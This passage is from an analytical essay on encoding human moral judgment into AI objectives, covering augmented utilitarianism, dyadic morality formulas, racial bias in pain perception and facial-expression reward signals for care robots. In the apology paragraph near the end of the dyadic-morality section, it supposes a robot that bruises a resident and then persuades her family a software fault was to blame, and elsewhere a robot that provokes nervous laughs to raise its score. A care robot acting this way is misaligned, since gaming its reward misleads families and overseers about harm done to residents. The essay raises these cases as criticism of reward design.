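To avoid this, intention, damage and vulnerability have to share a cluster, and the preference function has to combine them non-additively. A negative multiple of their product would work, because it is zero whenever any of the three is absent. The formula allows this, but the rule for forming clusters may prevent it. Aliman and Kester group correlated parameters and give each independent factor its own cluster. But two facts can be uncorrelated even when one changes the moral importance of the other, as in the dyad. In a home where most bruises are accidents,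 intention and bruising may be almost uncorrelated, so a designer who applied the rule literally would split up the dyad. The rule works only if "independent" refers to the factors' effects on people's judgments.

### A test with self-driving cars

In December 2025, Gros, Kester and colleagues tried to estimate such a function from real choices and published the results in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, most of them students, and analysed the answers of 87. Each participant read 24 scenarios in which a self-driving car faced an unavoidable dilemma, and chose one of two actions or no action. The scenarios varied in six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age (called "fair innings"), the legality of the car's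 action and environmental harm.

The function has two stages. If one action leads to a clearly less severe class of physical harm, the car takes it. Otherwise the car chooses using a weighted sum of the attributes. The first stage came from a pilot study in which physical harm dominated people's choices. The main experiment could not test it, because none of its scenarios included a choice between severe and mild physical harm.

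Psychological harm clearly affected the choices. In scenarios with little or no physical harm, severe trauma carried a penalty of 1.99, the largest of any attribute level and about twice the penalty for a severe traffic violation. The function counts the suffering of victims and people close to them, but it leaves out the feelings of the participants judging the scenarios, which were the basis of the 2019 argument for including affect.

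The model correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between the two actions in data held back from the fitting, compared with about 50% for guessing. Agreement among participants was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gros and colleagues call this "fair to moderate". The study estimated a single set of weights for the whole group, so those weights have to cover a lot of disagreement. The personal functions of the third step would need a more flexible model and, as Gros and colleagues note, more data.

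The weighted sum had no terms for interactions between attributes, although some participants described such interactions when asked how they had decided. They said, for example, that a victim's responsibility mattered less if the victim was a child. Gros and colleagues call for "interaction-aware structures", citing strong correlations between the attributes. The participants' comments are better evidence that such structures are needed, because high correlations between estimated weights can simply mean that the data don't separate two attributes well. Gros and colleagues treat the correlations this way when they drop or merge parameters to simplify the model.

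### Checking the function by simulation

The weights in a goal function come from what people say or choose while imagining a future event. Aliman and Kester distinguish between decision utility (what an observer infers from people's choices), predicted utility (how people expect to feel) and experienced utility (how they do feel). People predict their feelings poorly, and nobody can record an experience before it happens.

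"Preemptive simulation" is meant to narrow this gap before a system goes into use. Researchers would again present a possible event as a film, an audio story or virtual reality, but they would measure people's valence from moment to moment instead of asking for a single rating. Aliman and Kester call the measured quantity "artificially simulated future instant utility". The 2019 proposal adds it up over time and across people:

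U_TotalAS(s, a, s′) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt

Iₙ(t) is person n's valence at time t, and the integral runs from the start of the simulation to its end.

Suppose ten people watch a ten-minute film of the fast night round. One identifies with the anxious resident and stays at −0.8 throughout. The other nine are mildly pleased, at +0.1. The total is −0.8 × 10 + 9 × 0.1 × 10 = +1, so the simulation counts in favour of the fast round. With nineteen mildly pleased viewers, the total would be +11, although the distressed viewer would feel no better, so the check has the same weakness as the function it is supposed to validate.

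Adding over time hides distress in a similar way. A viewer who spends one minute at −0.9 and nine minutes at +0.2 finishes with a total of +0.9. The length of the film also matters, because thirty mildly pleasant minutes can outscore ten very pleasant ones. The measurements would record a separate curve for each person, so researchers could notice these cases by looking for the lowest points on each curve before adding anything up.

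People can also feel bad during a film without disapproving of what it shows. A truthful film about a resident dying peacefully, with good care, might make every viewer sad, and the integral would then count against the care.

Virtual reality may not bring the answers closer to people's real values either. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes how researchers studied the dilemmas of self-driving cars first with written vignettes and still images, then with interactive graphics and most recently with virtual reality, but it leaves open when a simple vignette is enough. In *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, Gros (2026) reports experiments with text, images and 3D video in which the more immersive formats led people to reason more about outcomes. This is a problem for augmented utilitarianism, which aims to capture more than outcomes. If a society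 elicited its weights with text and checked them in virtual reality, a mismatch might reflect only the change of format.

### Comparing feelings between people

Both formulas add numbers from different people, which makes sense only if the numbers mean the same thing for each person. The aggregate formula gives everyone a total weight of 1. This treats people equally as voters but doesn't measure how much is at stake for them. Someone who would barely notice the difference between the two night rounds gets the same total weight as the resident who lies awake in fear.

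The valence integral is meant to measure intensity directly, so it needs a common scale. Suppose the distressed viewer is stoical and reports −0.2 for a feeling that others would report as −0.8. The total rises from +1 to +7. Researchers could correct for stoicism by stretching each person's answers to fill the whole scale, but this would also treat the slight irritation of someone who is never very upset as equivalent to terror. Physiological measurements don't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to decide that a given heart rate means the same amount of unpleasantness in two people.

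Aliman and Kester give no rule for such comparisons. They could reply that society would settle the matter when people agree on a method of aggregation, which their procedure requires. That agreement would give the comparison some legitimacy, but a majority could still agree on a scale that understates the feelings of people who show little emotion.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) answers a related objection, that utilitarianism forces people to choose between incomparable situations. It argues that people make such choices when they have to, and that societies routinely decide how much to spend on individuals' education and health care. This is a good reason to think that refusing to compare is impractical, but it doesn't show that any particular comparison is accurate. People can also openly dispute a hospital budget, while they can easily overlook the comparison of feelings in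 a sum.

### Who chooses the parameters

The second step has large consequences because no choice of weights can account for a parameter, such as loneliness, that was left off the list.

In the self-driving car study, researchers drew candidate attributes from biomedical ethics and the theory of the moral dyad, and participants in earlier experiments rated how relevant they were. Gros and colleagues kept the five that had consistently ranked highest and added environmental harm because participants had suggested it. But 19% of participants in the new study said the six attributes completely defined the car's decisions, while 48% answered "maybe" and 33% "no".

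A longer list would not necessarily be fairer. Some participants wanted to include social status, which the researchers had left out for simplicity. Age was on the list, and in the scenarios with severe physical harm, the model's penalty for harming someone aged 20 to 49 was 1.77, compared with zero for someone over 80. A car that followed these weights would, other things being equal, direct harm towards old people. No participant was older than 54. Many participants had misgivings about ranking people by age, but their choices still did so. Gros and colleagues mention that German law prohibits such ranking. Only a legal constraint, or leaving age off the list, would have kept this discriminatory preference out of the car's decisions. Parameters for culture and place carry a similar risk, because they can stand in for protected traits.

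Aliman and Kester also allow experts, for example from the legislature, to write the function instead of society as a whole. The experts should try to reproduce the total that everyone's preferences would have given. This saves a great deal of work, but checking how well they have succeeded requires asking at least a sample of the people they represent. In a nursing home, that sample should include residents with dementia, who may find it hardest to assign weights to the items on a list.

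By 2022 Aliman and Kester had divided the task differently. For small-scale uses, they want an adjustable interface that lets each user set her own moral parameters. The resident could then choose calm over speed for her own room without outvoting anyone. For public or large-scale uses, a "stakeholder" (the organisation that runs the operation) writes the moral model within legal limits. The manufacturer is responsible for testing the system. So that auditors and courts can examine the system's decisions, it must also explain them by showing what it would have done in other circumstances.

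This arrangement makes it clearer who is responsible, but it gives up much of what the aggregate formula offered. The stakeholder in a nursing home is the operator, who pays the staff and benefits most from saving their time. Residents would depend on the law and on whatever say the operator gave them. Aliman and Kester's earlier recommendation that societies publish their goal functions would help, because a family could see that the operator had given calm a weight of 0.2.

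### Updating the function

Aliman and Kester expect any goal function to contain mistakes and to go out of date, so they propose a "socio-technological feedback loop" in which society writes a function, observes the system's effects, compares them with the validation measure and revises the function at regular intervals. In 2022 they defended this approach by arguing that all moral knowledge is fallible, so a starting point doesn't have to be proven correct as long as there is a way to correct it. They also advise that, in high-stakes cases, a system should ask a person rather than resolve moral uncertainty by itself.

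Fixing the validation measure in advance stops designers from choosing a flattering test afterwards, but the loop can only correct faults that the measure detects. Suppose the home measures average satisfaction, and after six months of fast night rounds nine people report 0.8 and the anxious resident reports 0.1. The average is 0.73, which looks like a success. Reporting the lowest score, or separate averages for different groups of residents, would reveal the problem.

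The loop may also be too slow. Aliman and Kester cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener's example of an automated bottle factory that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns he should have stopped it months earlier. People can also change faster than a society votes. *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (2023), which proposes using computer simulations to assess assistive technology in care, predicts that users' values and preferences will shift as their dementia progresses and as they gain experience with the devices. A resident who wanted the robot to wake her for her tablets in January may be terrified when it does so in June. An annual revision of the weights would come too late for her, so the robot would need a way to respond to her current wishes between revisions.

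## Moral judgment as an agent harming a patient

The moral dyad comes from the theory of dyadic morality, a psychological account of how people decide that an act is wrong. An early version, in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012), proposed that people compare events with a mental template of two perceived minds, an agent and a patient. Aliman and Kester drew on a later version in their 2019 proposal. However, the dyad consists of perceived intention, vulnerability and damage, and people can badly misjudge how much someone else suffers.

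### Harm as people perceive it

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) begins with a sentence containing an invented verb: "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers condemn the man without knowing what he did, because the sentence has an agent, an intention and a victim.

According to Schein and Gray, people condemn an act in proportion to how far it violates a norm, how much negative affect it arouses, and how much harm they perceive in it. Norm violation and negative affect aren't enough without perceived harm. Giving a stranger a million dollars breaks an expectation, and spitting in one's own soup before eating it both breaks an expectation and is disgusting, but neither seems immoral in the way that theft does. Harm in this sense requires both an agent and a patient, so an accidental fall doesn't count, however painful it is. People perceive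 this kind of harm intuitively and by degrees. For example, they would strongly condemn a chief executive who hit a two-year-old, but not a one-year-old who squashed an ant.

Schein and Gray think that seeing an act as harmful leads people to judge it wrong ("dyadic comparison"), and that judging it wrong leads them to see it as harmful ("dyadic completion"). The two processes can reinforce each other as people discuss an issue, which would help explain why moral opinions polarise.

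Culture affects moral judgment through beliefs about who can be harmed and how. Schein and Gray describe Brahmans in India who consider it highly immoral for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral, because they believe this condemns the father's soul to eternal suffering. A care robot that served such a son chicken could not recognise the offence from his health records, or from a list of moral patients that included only the living.

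### Reaction times and examples

Schein and Gray (2015), in *The Unifying Moral Dyad*, asked whether American-style political disputes over patriotism or chastity reflect different mechanisms of judgment in liberals and conservatives. They concluded that both groups use the same harm-based template. In one test, the time people took to call an act immoral predicted the time they took to call it harmful. When asked for an example of something morally wrong, more than 90% of people named a harmful act, such as murder or abuse.

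The reaction times show that the two judgments are linked, but not that one produces the other, since people might be quick to classify a familiar or vivid act in any respect. The examples show that harm comes to mind first, which leaves open whether people must also perceive harm to judge less typical acts wrong. Schein and Gray admit that the theory claimed more than the evidence supported when it first appeared, and present their 2018 paper as an attempt to narrow that gap.

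In *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022) also divide the theory's affective component into arousal in the body and a person's appraisal of an act, such as a rating of how disgusting it is. For the daughter who reads the night log, a wristband would measure arousal and a questionnaire would measure appraisal. A designer who follows Aliman and Kester's advice to include affect would have to decide which to measure.

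### Two rival accounts

Moral foundations theory, associated with Jonathan Haidt, holds that moral judgment has several distinct bases, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its supporters point to "harmless wrongs", such as consensual incest or eating a dog, which many people condemn although nobody seems to be hurt. If people really perceive no harm in these acts, their condemnation counts strongly against the dyadic theory.

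Schein and Gray reply that researchers declared the acts harmless, while participants report substantial harm in them. They also argue that the acts are weird, and that weirdness is itself a norm violation. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an article by dyadic researchers published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, lists several tests of the two theories against each other, including whether judgments of harm differ from other moral judgments and whether liberals are blind to loyalty and purity.

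A response from the other side, also published by SPSP, calls this research a "bait-and-switch". It argues that the tests compare a weak claim, that harm is central to moral judgment, with a caricature of moral foundations theory in which the mind contains five sealed modules. According to the response, the dyadic researchers then claim support for the much stronger view that every moral concern reduces to harm. It also objects that they define harm so broadly that it covers personal, group, institutional and spiritual offences.

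The last objection is serious because if damage to a soul or a community counts as harm whenever someone perceives it, it is hard to think of a wrong that could refute the theory. Still, the dispute matters less to a designer than one might expect. A designer who accepts moral foundations theory would give purity its own parameter, and one who accepts the dyadic theory would treat impurity as a kind of harm, but both would need to find out what the son believes about chicken.

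In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) reject the search for a single essence of morality, and they see the dyadic theory as part of that search. They propose that people sort acts into "morally right" and "morally wrong" with the same skill they use to sort other things. Someone who repeatedly hears that hitting is wrong becomes quick at condemning it, just as a frequent traveler becomes quick at deciding what to pack.

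Context affects each categorisation. In an experiment that McHugh and colleagues describe, people were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats after reading that someone had used one when a boat sank than after reading that the ball was worn. Similarly, a lie that covers for a colleague may belong in a different category from one that gives him time to confess. The account also offers an explanation for "moral dumbfounding", in which people condemn a taboo act but can't say why. It holds that because people rarely discuss taboos, they have practised condemning these acts but not giving reasons.

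If McHugh and colleagues are right, a formula with fixed terms could match people's habits in familiar situations and fail in new ones. But their account offers designers little to replace the formula with, because it predicts that judgments will vary with context and includes no rule for how they will vary.

### Varshney's equations

Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, rewrites the theory in a form that software could compute. Varshney does not test anything empirically, defend the theory against its rivals, or present evidence that it describes people accurately.

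The model has five variables:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Perceived intentionality of the agent | How deliberate a carer's rough grip seems |
| P | Perceived vulnerability of the patient | How easily the resident seems to get hurt |
| H | Perceived causality of the harm | How clearly the grip seems to cause damage |
| S | Observed suffering | The resident cries out |
| W | Perceived moral wrongness | The daughter's condemnation |

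Suffering depends on vulnerability and harm, and wrongness depends on intentionality and suffering:

S = f_S(P, H, U_S)

W = f_W(A, S, U_W)

The U terms stand for influences from outside the model. A, P and H have U terms of their own, through which culture can affect them. Varshney uses a simple product as a placeholder for the exact function:

W = A·P·H

Separate clusters in Aliman and Kester's sum would miss this kind of interaction. Damaging a rock isn't wrong on this formula, because P is zero. But a blow that misses completely isn't wrong either, because H is zero, unless H includes the damage that people can imagine.

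Varshney later adds two parameters:

W = k(A·P·H)^α

The weight k is larger for acts such as breaking a sacred taboo. The exponent α represents a culture's sensitivity, and Varshney associates values above 1 with vigilant cultures, where even minor events cause outrage. Whether the formula behaves this way depends on the scale used for A, P and H, which anyone using the formula would have to settle first. If they run from 0 to 1, raising α from 1 to 2 changes a product of 0.5 to 0.25, so the more vigilant culture is less outraged. With ratings from 1 to 7, raising α increases W.

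### Typecasting, completion and inferred intent

Varshney adds three "operators" for ways in which moral judgment departs from ordinary causal reasoning.

The typecasting operator makes agency (A) and vulnerability (P) inversely proportional, A ∝ 1/P. People who see someone as a powerful agent find it hard to see them as a victim, so a villain gets little sympathy for a traumatic childhood. For the same reason, a resident with dementia who hits her carers may seem less vulnerable, although she is as easily injured as before.

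The notation can cause a mistake here. In the product, A belongs to the carer and P to the resident, whereas typecasting relates two perceptions of one person. If a programmer applied A = c/P to the pair, where c is a constant, the result would be

W = (c/P)·P·H = cH

and the resident's vulnerability would drop out of the calculation. The software therefore needs separate values of A and P for each person.

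The completion operator fills in a missing agent or patient. When people condemn an act with no obvious victim, they may name society or the environment as the victim. When they see suffering without an obvious cause, they may blame the government or God. If a resident falls while alone at night, her family may hold the robot or its operator responsible. A system that copied the completion operator would also find a victim for any harmless practice that enough people disliked.

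The valence-dependent operator lets the outcome change the intention that people infer:

A_inferred = g(valence(S), A)

Varshney bases it on the Knobe effect. A chief executive starts a profitable programme and says he doesn't care about its environmental side effect. People call the side effect intentional if it harms the environment and unintentional if it helps, although his attitude is the same in both cases.

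Varshney also writes the inference as Bayes' rule, Pr(A | S, H) ∝ Pr(S | A, H)·Pr(A). Suppose the daughter initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a carer meant to hurt her mother. She expects a bruise 90% of the time if he did and 30% if he didn't. When she sees a bruise, her estimate should rise to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. This update is reasonable, but the rule doesn't explain the Knobe effect, because a good side effect should likewise count as evidence of a good intention. The asymmetry therefore has to come from g.

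People check the intent they have inferred by asking whether the harm would have happened without that intent. If so, they reclassify the event as a tragedy. Varshney has the software infer intent, run this check and apply typecasting before it calculates W. Even with the check, a carer assigned to the frailest residents could look more malicious than his colleagues only because his residents bruise more easily.

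### Many people, two roles

The template has room for one agent and one patient, so larger events have to fit into it. Varshney's node collapse operator merges a group into a single agent or patient and divides the group's value among its members:

A_individual = A_group / n

P_individual = P_group / n

The first equation represents the bystander effect, in which responsibility seems to shrink as more people share it. The second represents compassion fade, the finding that people feel less outrage as the number of victims grows.

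Suppose a careless night schedule harms thirty residents, and observers see them as one group with a vulnerability of 0.9. With A = 0.8 and H = 0.7, the wrongness W is 0.504, the same as if the schedule had harmed one resident with that vulnerability. The formula may accurately describe people's indifference to large numbers, but it would be a bad goal for a robot that plans schedules, because a robot that minimised W would have no reason to prefer harming one resident to harming thirty.

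Organisations are also hard to fit into this account. Observers tend to look for one person to blame, usually the chief executive, and feel less outrage when there isn't one. In a chain of command, they treat the person in the middle as a tool. If an operator tells the robot to rush its visits, people might therefore blame only the operator, or blame the robot if they don't know about the instruction.

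### When people see unequal pain

Suppose a hurried carer is about to turn two residents roughly in bed, and the robot has time to take over for only one of them. Observers rate the carer's intentionality at 0.8 and the harm at 0.7 in both cases. They see the first resident's vulnerability as 0.9 and the second's as 0.5:

W₁ = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504

W₂ = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28

A robot that minimises perceived wrongness will always help the first resident, even if her harm is only 0.4, because 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.288, which is more than the second resident's 0.28. To match the first resident's score of 0.504, the second would need a harm of 1.26, but the scale ends at 1.

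This would be right if the first resident had brittle bones and the second didn't. But if both feel the same pain, the second gets less protection only because observers underestimate how much she feels.

People do make such errors. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, showed Americans a photograph of a Black or a White person. Participants rated how much pain that person would feel in 18 situations, from a paper cut to a hand slammed in a car door. In all four of these groups, the ratings were lower for the Black person:

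| Participants | Size of the difference (d) |
|---|---|
| 240 White people | 0.51 |
| 35 Black people | 0.84 |
| 43 nurses and nursing students | 0.72 |
| 60 people who saw racially ambiguous faces labelled "Black" or "White" | 0.67 |

The measure d is the difference measured in standard deviations, and 0.5 is usually considered a medium effect. The first result is the most secure, because the other three depended on statistical adjustments, mainly for how much pain participants said they would feel themselves. The difference among nurses was also no longer significant when Trawalter and colleagues included 13 people who had guessed the hypothesis.

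Racial attitudes didn't explain the bias in the first experiment. Two further experiments suggested that social status did, apparently because participants assumed that a harder life makes people tougher. In a nursing home, the same assumption could make publicly funded residents of any race seem less vulnerable.

Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, linked the underestimation of Black people's pain to false beliefs about biology. White laypeople who more strongly endorsed these beliefs rated a Black person's pain lower than a White person's. In a second study, 222 White medical students and residents rated the pain of a Black and a White patient from 0 to 10 and judged statements about biological differences between the races. According to Lujan and DiCarlo (2024), in *Misunderstanding of race as biology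 has deep negative biological and social consequences*, 40% of the first- and second-year students believed that Black people have thicker skin.

About half the trainees held false beliefs of this kind. According to the summary in *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population*, those trainees rated the Black patient's pain lower and recommended worse treatment. Trainees without the beliefs rated the Black patient's pain higher than the White patient's and showed no bias in treatment. These perceptions therefore vary with people's false beliefs and affect care as well as opinions.

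Many experiments on moral judgment would miss this because they don't specify who the people in a scenario are. *The Moral Psychology of Raceless, Genderless Strangers* argues that such experiments reveal the structure of moral acts but may not generalise. Asking whether people condemn "shooting someone" is different from asking what liberals and conservatives think of a White police officer shooting a Black suspect. Political views may also affect P. *Moral Disagreement via a Universal Harm-Based Mind* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2025) argues that liberals and conservatives share a concern with harm but make different assumptions about vulnerability.

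### Measuring perception in context

Perceptions of agency and vulnerability differ between groups, so Varshney recommends measuring them within a particular community instead of averaging them over everyone. Averaging young city-dwellers in Tokyo with farmers in Peru would produce a "ghost model" that describes neither. Varshney suggests collecting perceptions separately from the people a policy affects, the people who carry it out and the public who will judge it.

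This is good advice for finding out what people think, since asking only a home's staff how distressing night visits are would miss what the residents know. But it doesn't correct an error that everyone shares. If everyone in a community underestimates a minority's pain, a more local survey will only measure that underestimate more precisely.

It also doesn't settle what to do when communities disagree. Varshney includes a term for the extra vulnerability that people attribute to their own group:

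P_in-group = P_baseline + Δ

Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and Δ is 0.4. Nine majority residents rate their own group's vulnerability at 0.9 and the minority's at 0.5, while one minority resident does the reverse. Instructions to the robot based on the two local measurements would contradict each other. Averaging all ten people's ratings gives 0.86 for the majority and 0.54 for the minority. Averaging the two groups with equal weight gives 0.7 for both, so in this case a "ghost model" would be the fairest option.

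A designer could also set Δ to zero. Writing the theory as algebra helps here because it makes a prejudice a visible term that someone can remove. But this works only for prejudice in favour of one's own group. The Black participants in Trawalter and colleagues' second experiment also gave lower ratings to the Black person. If that result holds up in a larger sample, part of the bias is in the baseline and would remain after Δ was set to zero.

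Varshney proposes that language models could do much of the measuring, either by rating a scenario directly or by answering as a member of a given community. Varshney also notes that these models lean towards Western perspectives and can reproduce people's in-group biases. In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (2024), Deb and Rodman repeated Hoffman and colleagues' medical study with two models from early 2024, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They gave each model the age, sex and training year of the original participants.

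Pain ratings didn't differ significantly by race overall, but Black patients were less likely to receive a high rating where false beliefs were present. This pattern didn't differ significantly between models and people. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements, compared with 9% for GPT-4 and 12% for the trainees. The estimate of how false beliefs affected the ratings was very imprecise, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the results are a reason to check a model's ratings of vulnerability against patients' own reports before putting them into a formula.

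### Describing a judgment and adopting it

A description of moral judgment succeeds if it predicts what people will condemn, even when they are mistaken, but an objective function specifies what a system should bring about. Schein and Gray quote the health writer John Harvey Kellogg, who in 1890 repeated the claim that masturbation had done more damage to humanity than plague or war. The dyadic theory explains his condemnation well, since he perceived enormous harm. A system designed to minimize the harm he perceived would have made preventing masturbation one of its highest priorities.

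Varshney applies the theory to AI policy, moving from how people make moral judgments to what AI systems should do. One proposal is that an AI system should assess who could suffer from an action instead of checking a list of forbidden topics. This is a sensible use of the theory because it directs attention to the patient and could cover dangers that nobody has listed. However, the system would need to estimate suffering more accurately than the observers perceive it.

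Other proposals concern how people see the system. Varshney recommends being open about an AI system's limits and, after a failure, apologizing with an explanation of the technical cause, so that people infer less intent. This is reasonable if the explanation is true, but making it part of an objective creates an incentive for reward hacking. If a robot bruises a resident and then persuades her family that a software limit was to blame, A might fall from 0.8 to 0.2. With P = 0.9 and H = 0.7, W would drop from 0.504 to 0.126 even though the bruise was the same.

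One reason to still take people's judgments seriously is that a system that ignores them has to follow someone else's, most likely its designers'. Aliman and Kester want society to write the goal function partly for this reason. A compromise would be to model how people would judge if they had no false beliefs about the facts. Hoffman and colleagues' results partly support this, because trainees without false beliefs showed no bias in treatment. But those trainees still rated the two patients' pain differently. Someone would also have to decide which beliefs to correct, which goes beyond describing how people judge.

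A nursing home could instead use the dyadic theory only to predict how people will react. If families are likely to see intent behind every bruise, the home can have the robot keep a clear record of each visit. The robot's objective would base a resident's vulnerability on a clinical assessment and her own reports of pain. The home would have to audit those assessments by group, since the nurses who fill them in may make the same assumptions as everyone else.

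## Facial expressions as a reward signal

Questionnaires and clinical assessments are slow, but a camera can record a resident's reactions while the robot is still in her room. Several research groups have tried to use these reactions as a reward signal.

A classifier, trained on labelled pictures, estimates how strongly the recorded face shows each of several emotions. A formula combines the estimates into a score, and the learning algorithm uses that score as the reward. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, the robot keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect from action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

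Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for speaking softly to a resident is 0.2, α is 0.1 and the visit then ends. If her expression is scored 0.8, the estimate rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.26. If it is scored −0.6, the estimate falls to 0.12, and the robot becomes less likely to speak softly. When Moerland and colleagues surveyed the field in 2017, few researchers had used human emotion as a teaching signal, and they left open whether it would work.

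### The Social Reward Function

*A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (Kingsford, 2022) offers a ready-made reward of this kind as a software library. Designers can't simulate the people a social robot will meet, so the robot has to learn from real encounters, which are scarce. Kingsford argues that infants can learn from limited experience because evolution has given them a head start, including some ability to recognise faces and simple expressions. The reward, called the Social Reward Function, is meant to give robots a similar head start without building in the habits of any one culture.

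It has three components: facial expression, emotion in the voice, and the presence of a person. Kingsford left out touch because some robots' shapes might invite touching and inflate their scores. The formula for the face and voice is

r = k₁(w₁ · x₁) + k₂(w₂ · x₂)

Here x₁ lists how strongly the face shows each emotion, w₁ lists the weight the designer gives each emotion, and k₁ sets how much the face counts. The second term does the same for the voice. Suppose the facial weights are 0.8 for happiness, −0.6 for fear and 0 for every other emotion. With k₁ = 1, a purely happy face scores 0.8 and a purely frightened one −0.6. A nervous laugh that the classifier rates 0.8 for happiness and 0.6 for fear scores 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, which gives the robot some incentive to provoke it again.

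Kingsford first tested the classifiers on people whose faces and voices were not in the training data. The face classifier chose the right label 69% of the time. The three voice classifiers were right about a third of the time, according to the main text, but an appendix lists 16% for one of them.

The test of the whole function used 437 ten-second clips from YouTube videos of interviews, debates, Senate hearings and people crying. Each clip had a human label, from −2 to +2, for how much a robot should be rewarded for causing the scene. The function's scores had a correlation of 0.491 with the labels and accounted for about a quarter of their variation. The correlation was 0.486 using the face alone and 0.142 using the voice alone, so the voice added almost nothing to the face.

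The overall correlation hides a fault in the scoring of neutral clips. Their median score was −0.119, lower than the −0.046 of the slightly negative clips. There were only 26 slightly negative clips, so the order might not hold in a larger sample, but a robot trained on these scores would earn more reward for mildly upsetting someone than for having an ordinary conversation. Kingsford found that the classifiers often mistook forceful but neutral speech for anger or fear. A robot might therefore lose points every time it visits a resident who talks loudly because she is hard of hearing.

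Kingsford did not train a robot with the function. COVID restrictions ruled out experiments with robots, and none of ten existing datasets was suitable for a test. The correlation shows that the score carries some information about human scenes, but it doesn't show what a robot would learn to do to raise the score.

### Two experiments with trained systems

Earlier researchers had gone further and let facial reactions change what a system did. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) worked with Sketch RNN, a model that draws simple pictures, such as cats and crabs. In a pilot study, 7 people rated 30 sketches. Their ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41).

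Jaques and colleagues recorded the faces of 28 people looking at 334 sketches by Sketch RNN, a model that makes each drawing from a list of 128 numbers. They compared each expression with that person's average expression. One network learned to predict viewers' expressions from the list, and another learned to alter the list so that the predicted expressions became more favorable. The first network was in effect a reward model, trained on facial expressions instead of explicit judgments.

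In a double-blind test with 76 people, the new model's sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness than the original model's. Contentment and concentration also changed in the intended direction, but not significantly. Another 79 people compared sketches in pairs and preferred the new model's 2,843 times and the original model's 1,770 times. The preference result is more convincing, because people might not have preferred the sketches of a system that had only found a way to make them smile.

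The recordings still contained many misleading smiles. People smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures and at their own faces on the webcam, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. People's sadness scores also rose as they saw more sketches.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, studied "implicit" feedback, meaning reactions that people show without intending to instruct the system. Seventeen participants, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi without knowing they were teaching anything. The taxi gained 6 points for a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on its score, so they had a reason to care how it did.

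Cui and colleagues trained a network to predict from facial muscle movements and head motion which of the three events had just happened, rather than to name emotions. This avoids assuming that a smile means approval. In their data, smiles were among the most common gestures but were not strongly related to good or bad events, whereas frowning eyebrows tended to follow bad ones.

To check whether the faces held any information, the six researchers watched the recordings with the meaning of the objects hidden and tried to rank the objects by value. Five did better than chance on average, but only one did so significantly after correction for multiple tests. The network also did better than chance on held-out episodes.

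In the live test, the system treated each reaction as evidence about what the observer wanted. There are six ways to assign three values to three objects, and the taxi began by considering all of them equally likely. Suppose that after it hits a certain object, the network gives a 50% chance that the event was worth +6, 30% that it was −1 and 20% that it was −5. Three such readings, if they are independent, raise the probability of +6 to

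0.5³ / (0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³) = 0.125/0.16 ≈ 78%

Weak signals can therefore add up to a fairly confident conclusion. With 9 of 10 new observers, the taxi earned more than a random policy would have, and in 7 cases it ended up assigning the highest probability to a ranking that leads to the best behaviour. Cui and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. The setting was also easy, with only six possible goals and an observer who had nothing else to look at.

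Newer research uses brain signals instead of facial expressions. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm trained to move objects around obstacles, with a reward decoded from a person's neural responses. The arm did significantly better than one trained with a sparse reward, which seldom gives feedback, and about as well as one trained with a dense reward, which gives feedback often. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) also uses neural signals. These signals may be harder to fake than a smile, but decoding them still requires working out what the person was responding to.

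### Which action caused the smile

Reinforcement learning requires working out which of many actions earned a reward, a problem called credit assignment. Jaques and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by averaging a viewer's expression over the whole time a sketch was on screen. But a robot acts continuously, and the timing of people's reactions varies. Reactions in the taxi experiment tended to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. A robot arm like the one in Cui and colleagues' second task, which receives a new command every 25 milliseconds, carries out 256 commands in that span.

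Jaques and colleagues describe an older method that spreads the reward from a button press over the preceding steps, according to how long people usually take to press. Faces complicate this because people also react to what they expect to happen. A resident who winces as the robot reaches for her arm is responding to something it hasn't done yet, but the method would attribute her wince to whatever the robot did just before. The best version of Cui and colleagues' network used only the facial expressions from the event onwards, so it missed reactions that came before it.

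For the arm, which sorted cans from other rubbish, Cui and colleagues avoided the timing problem by scoring each whole attempt by the average positivity of the observers' faces. When they pooled the scores across observers, the resulting ranking of eight attempts agreed well with the true one (0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Averaging shows which attempt people liked, but not which movement within it. It also requires several observers, and a resident at night is usually alone.

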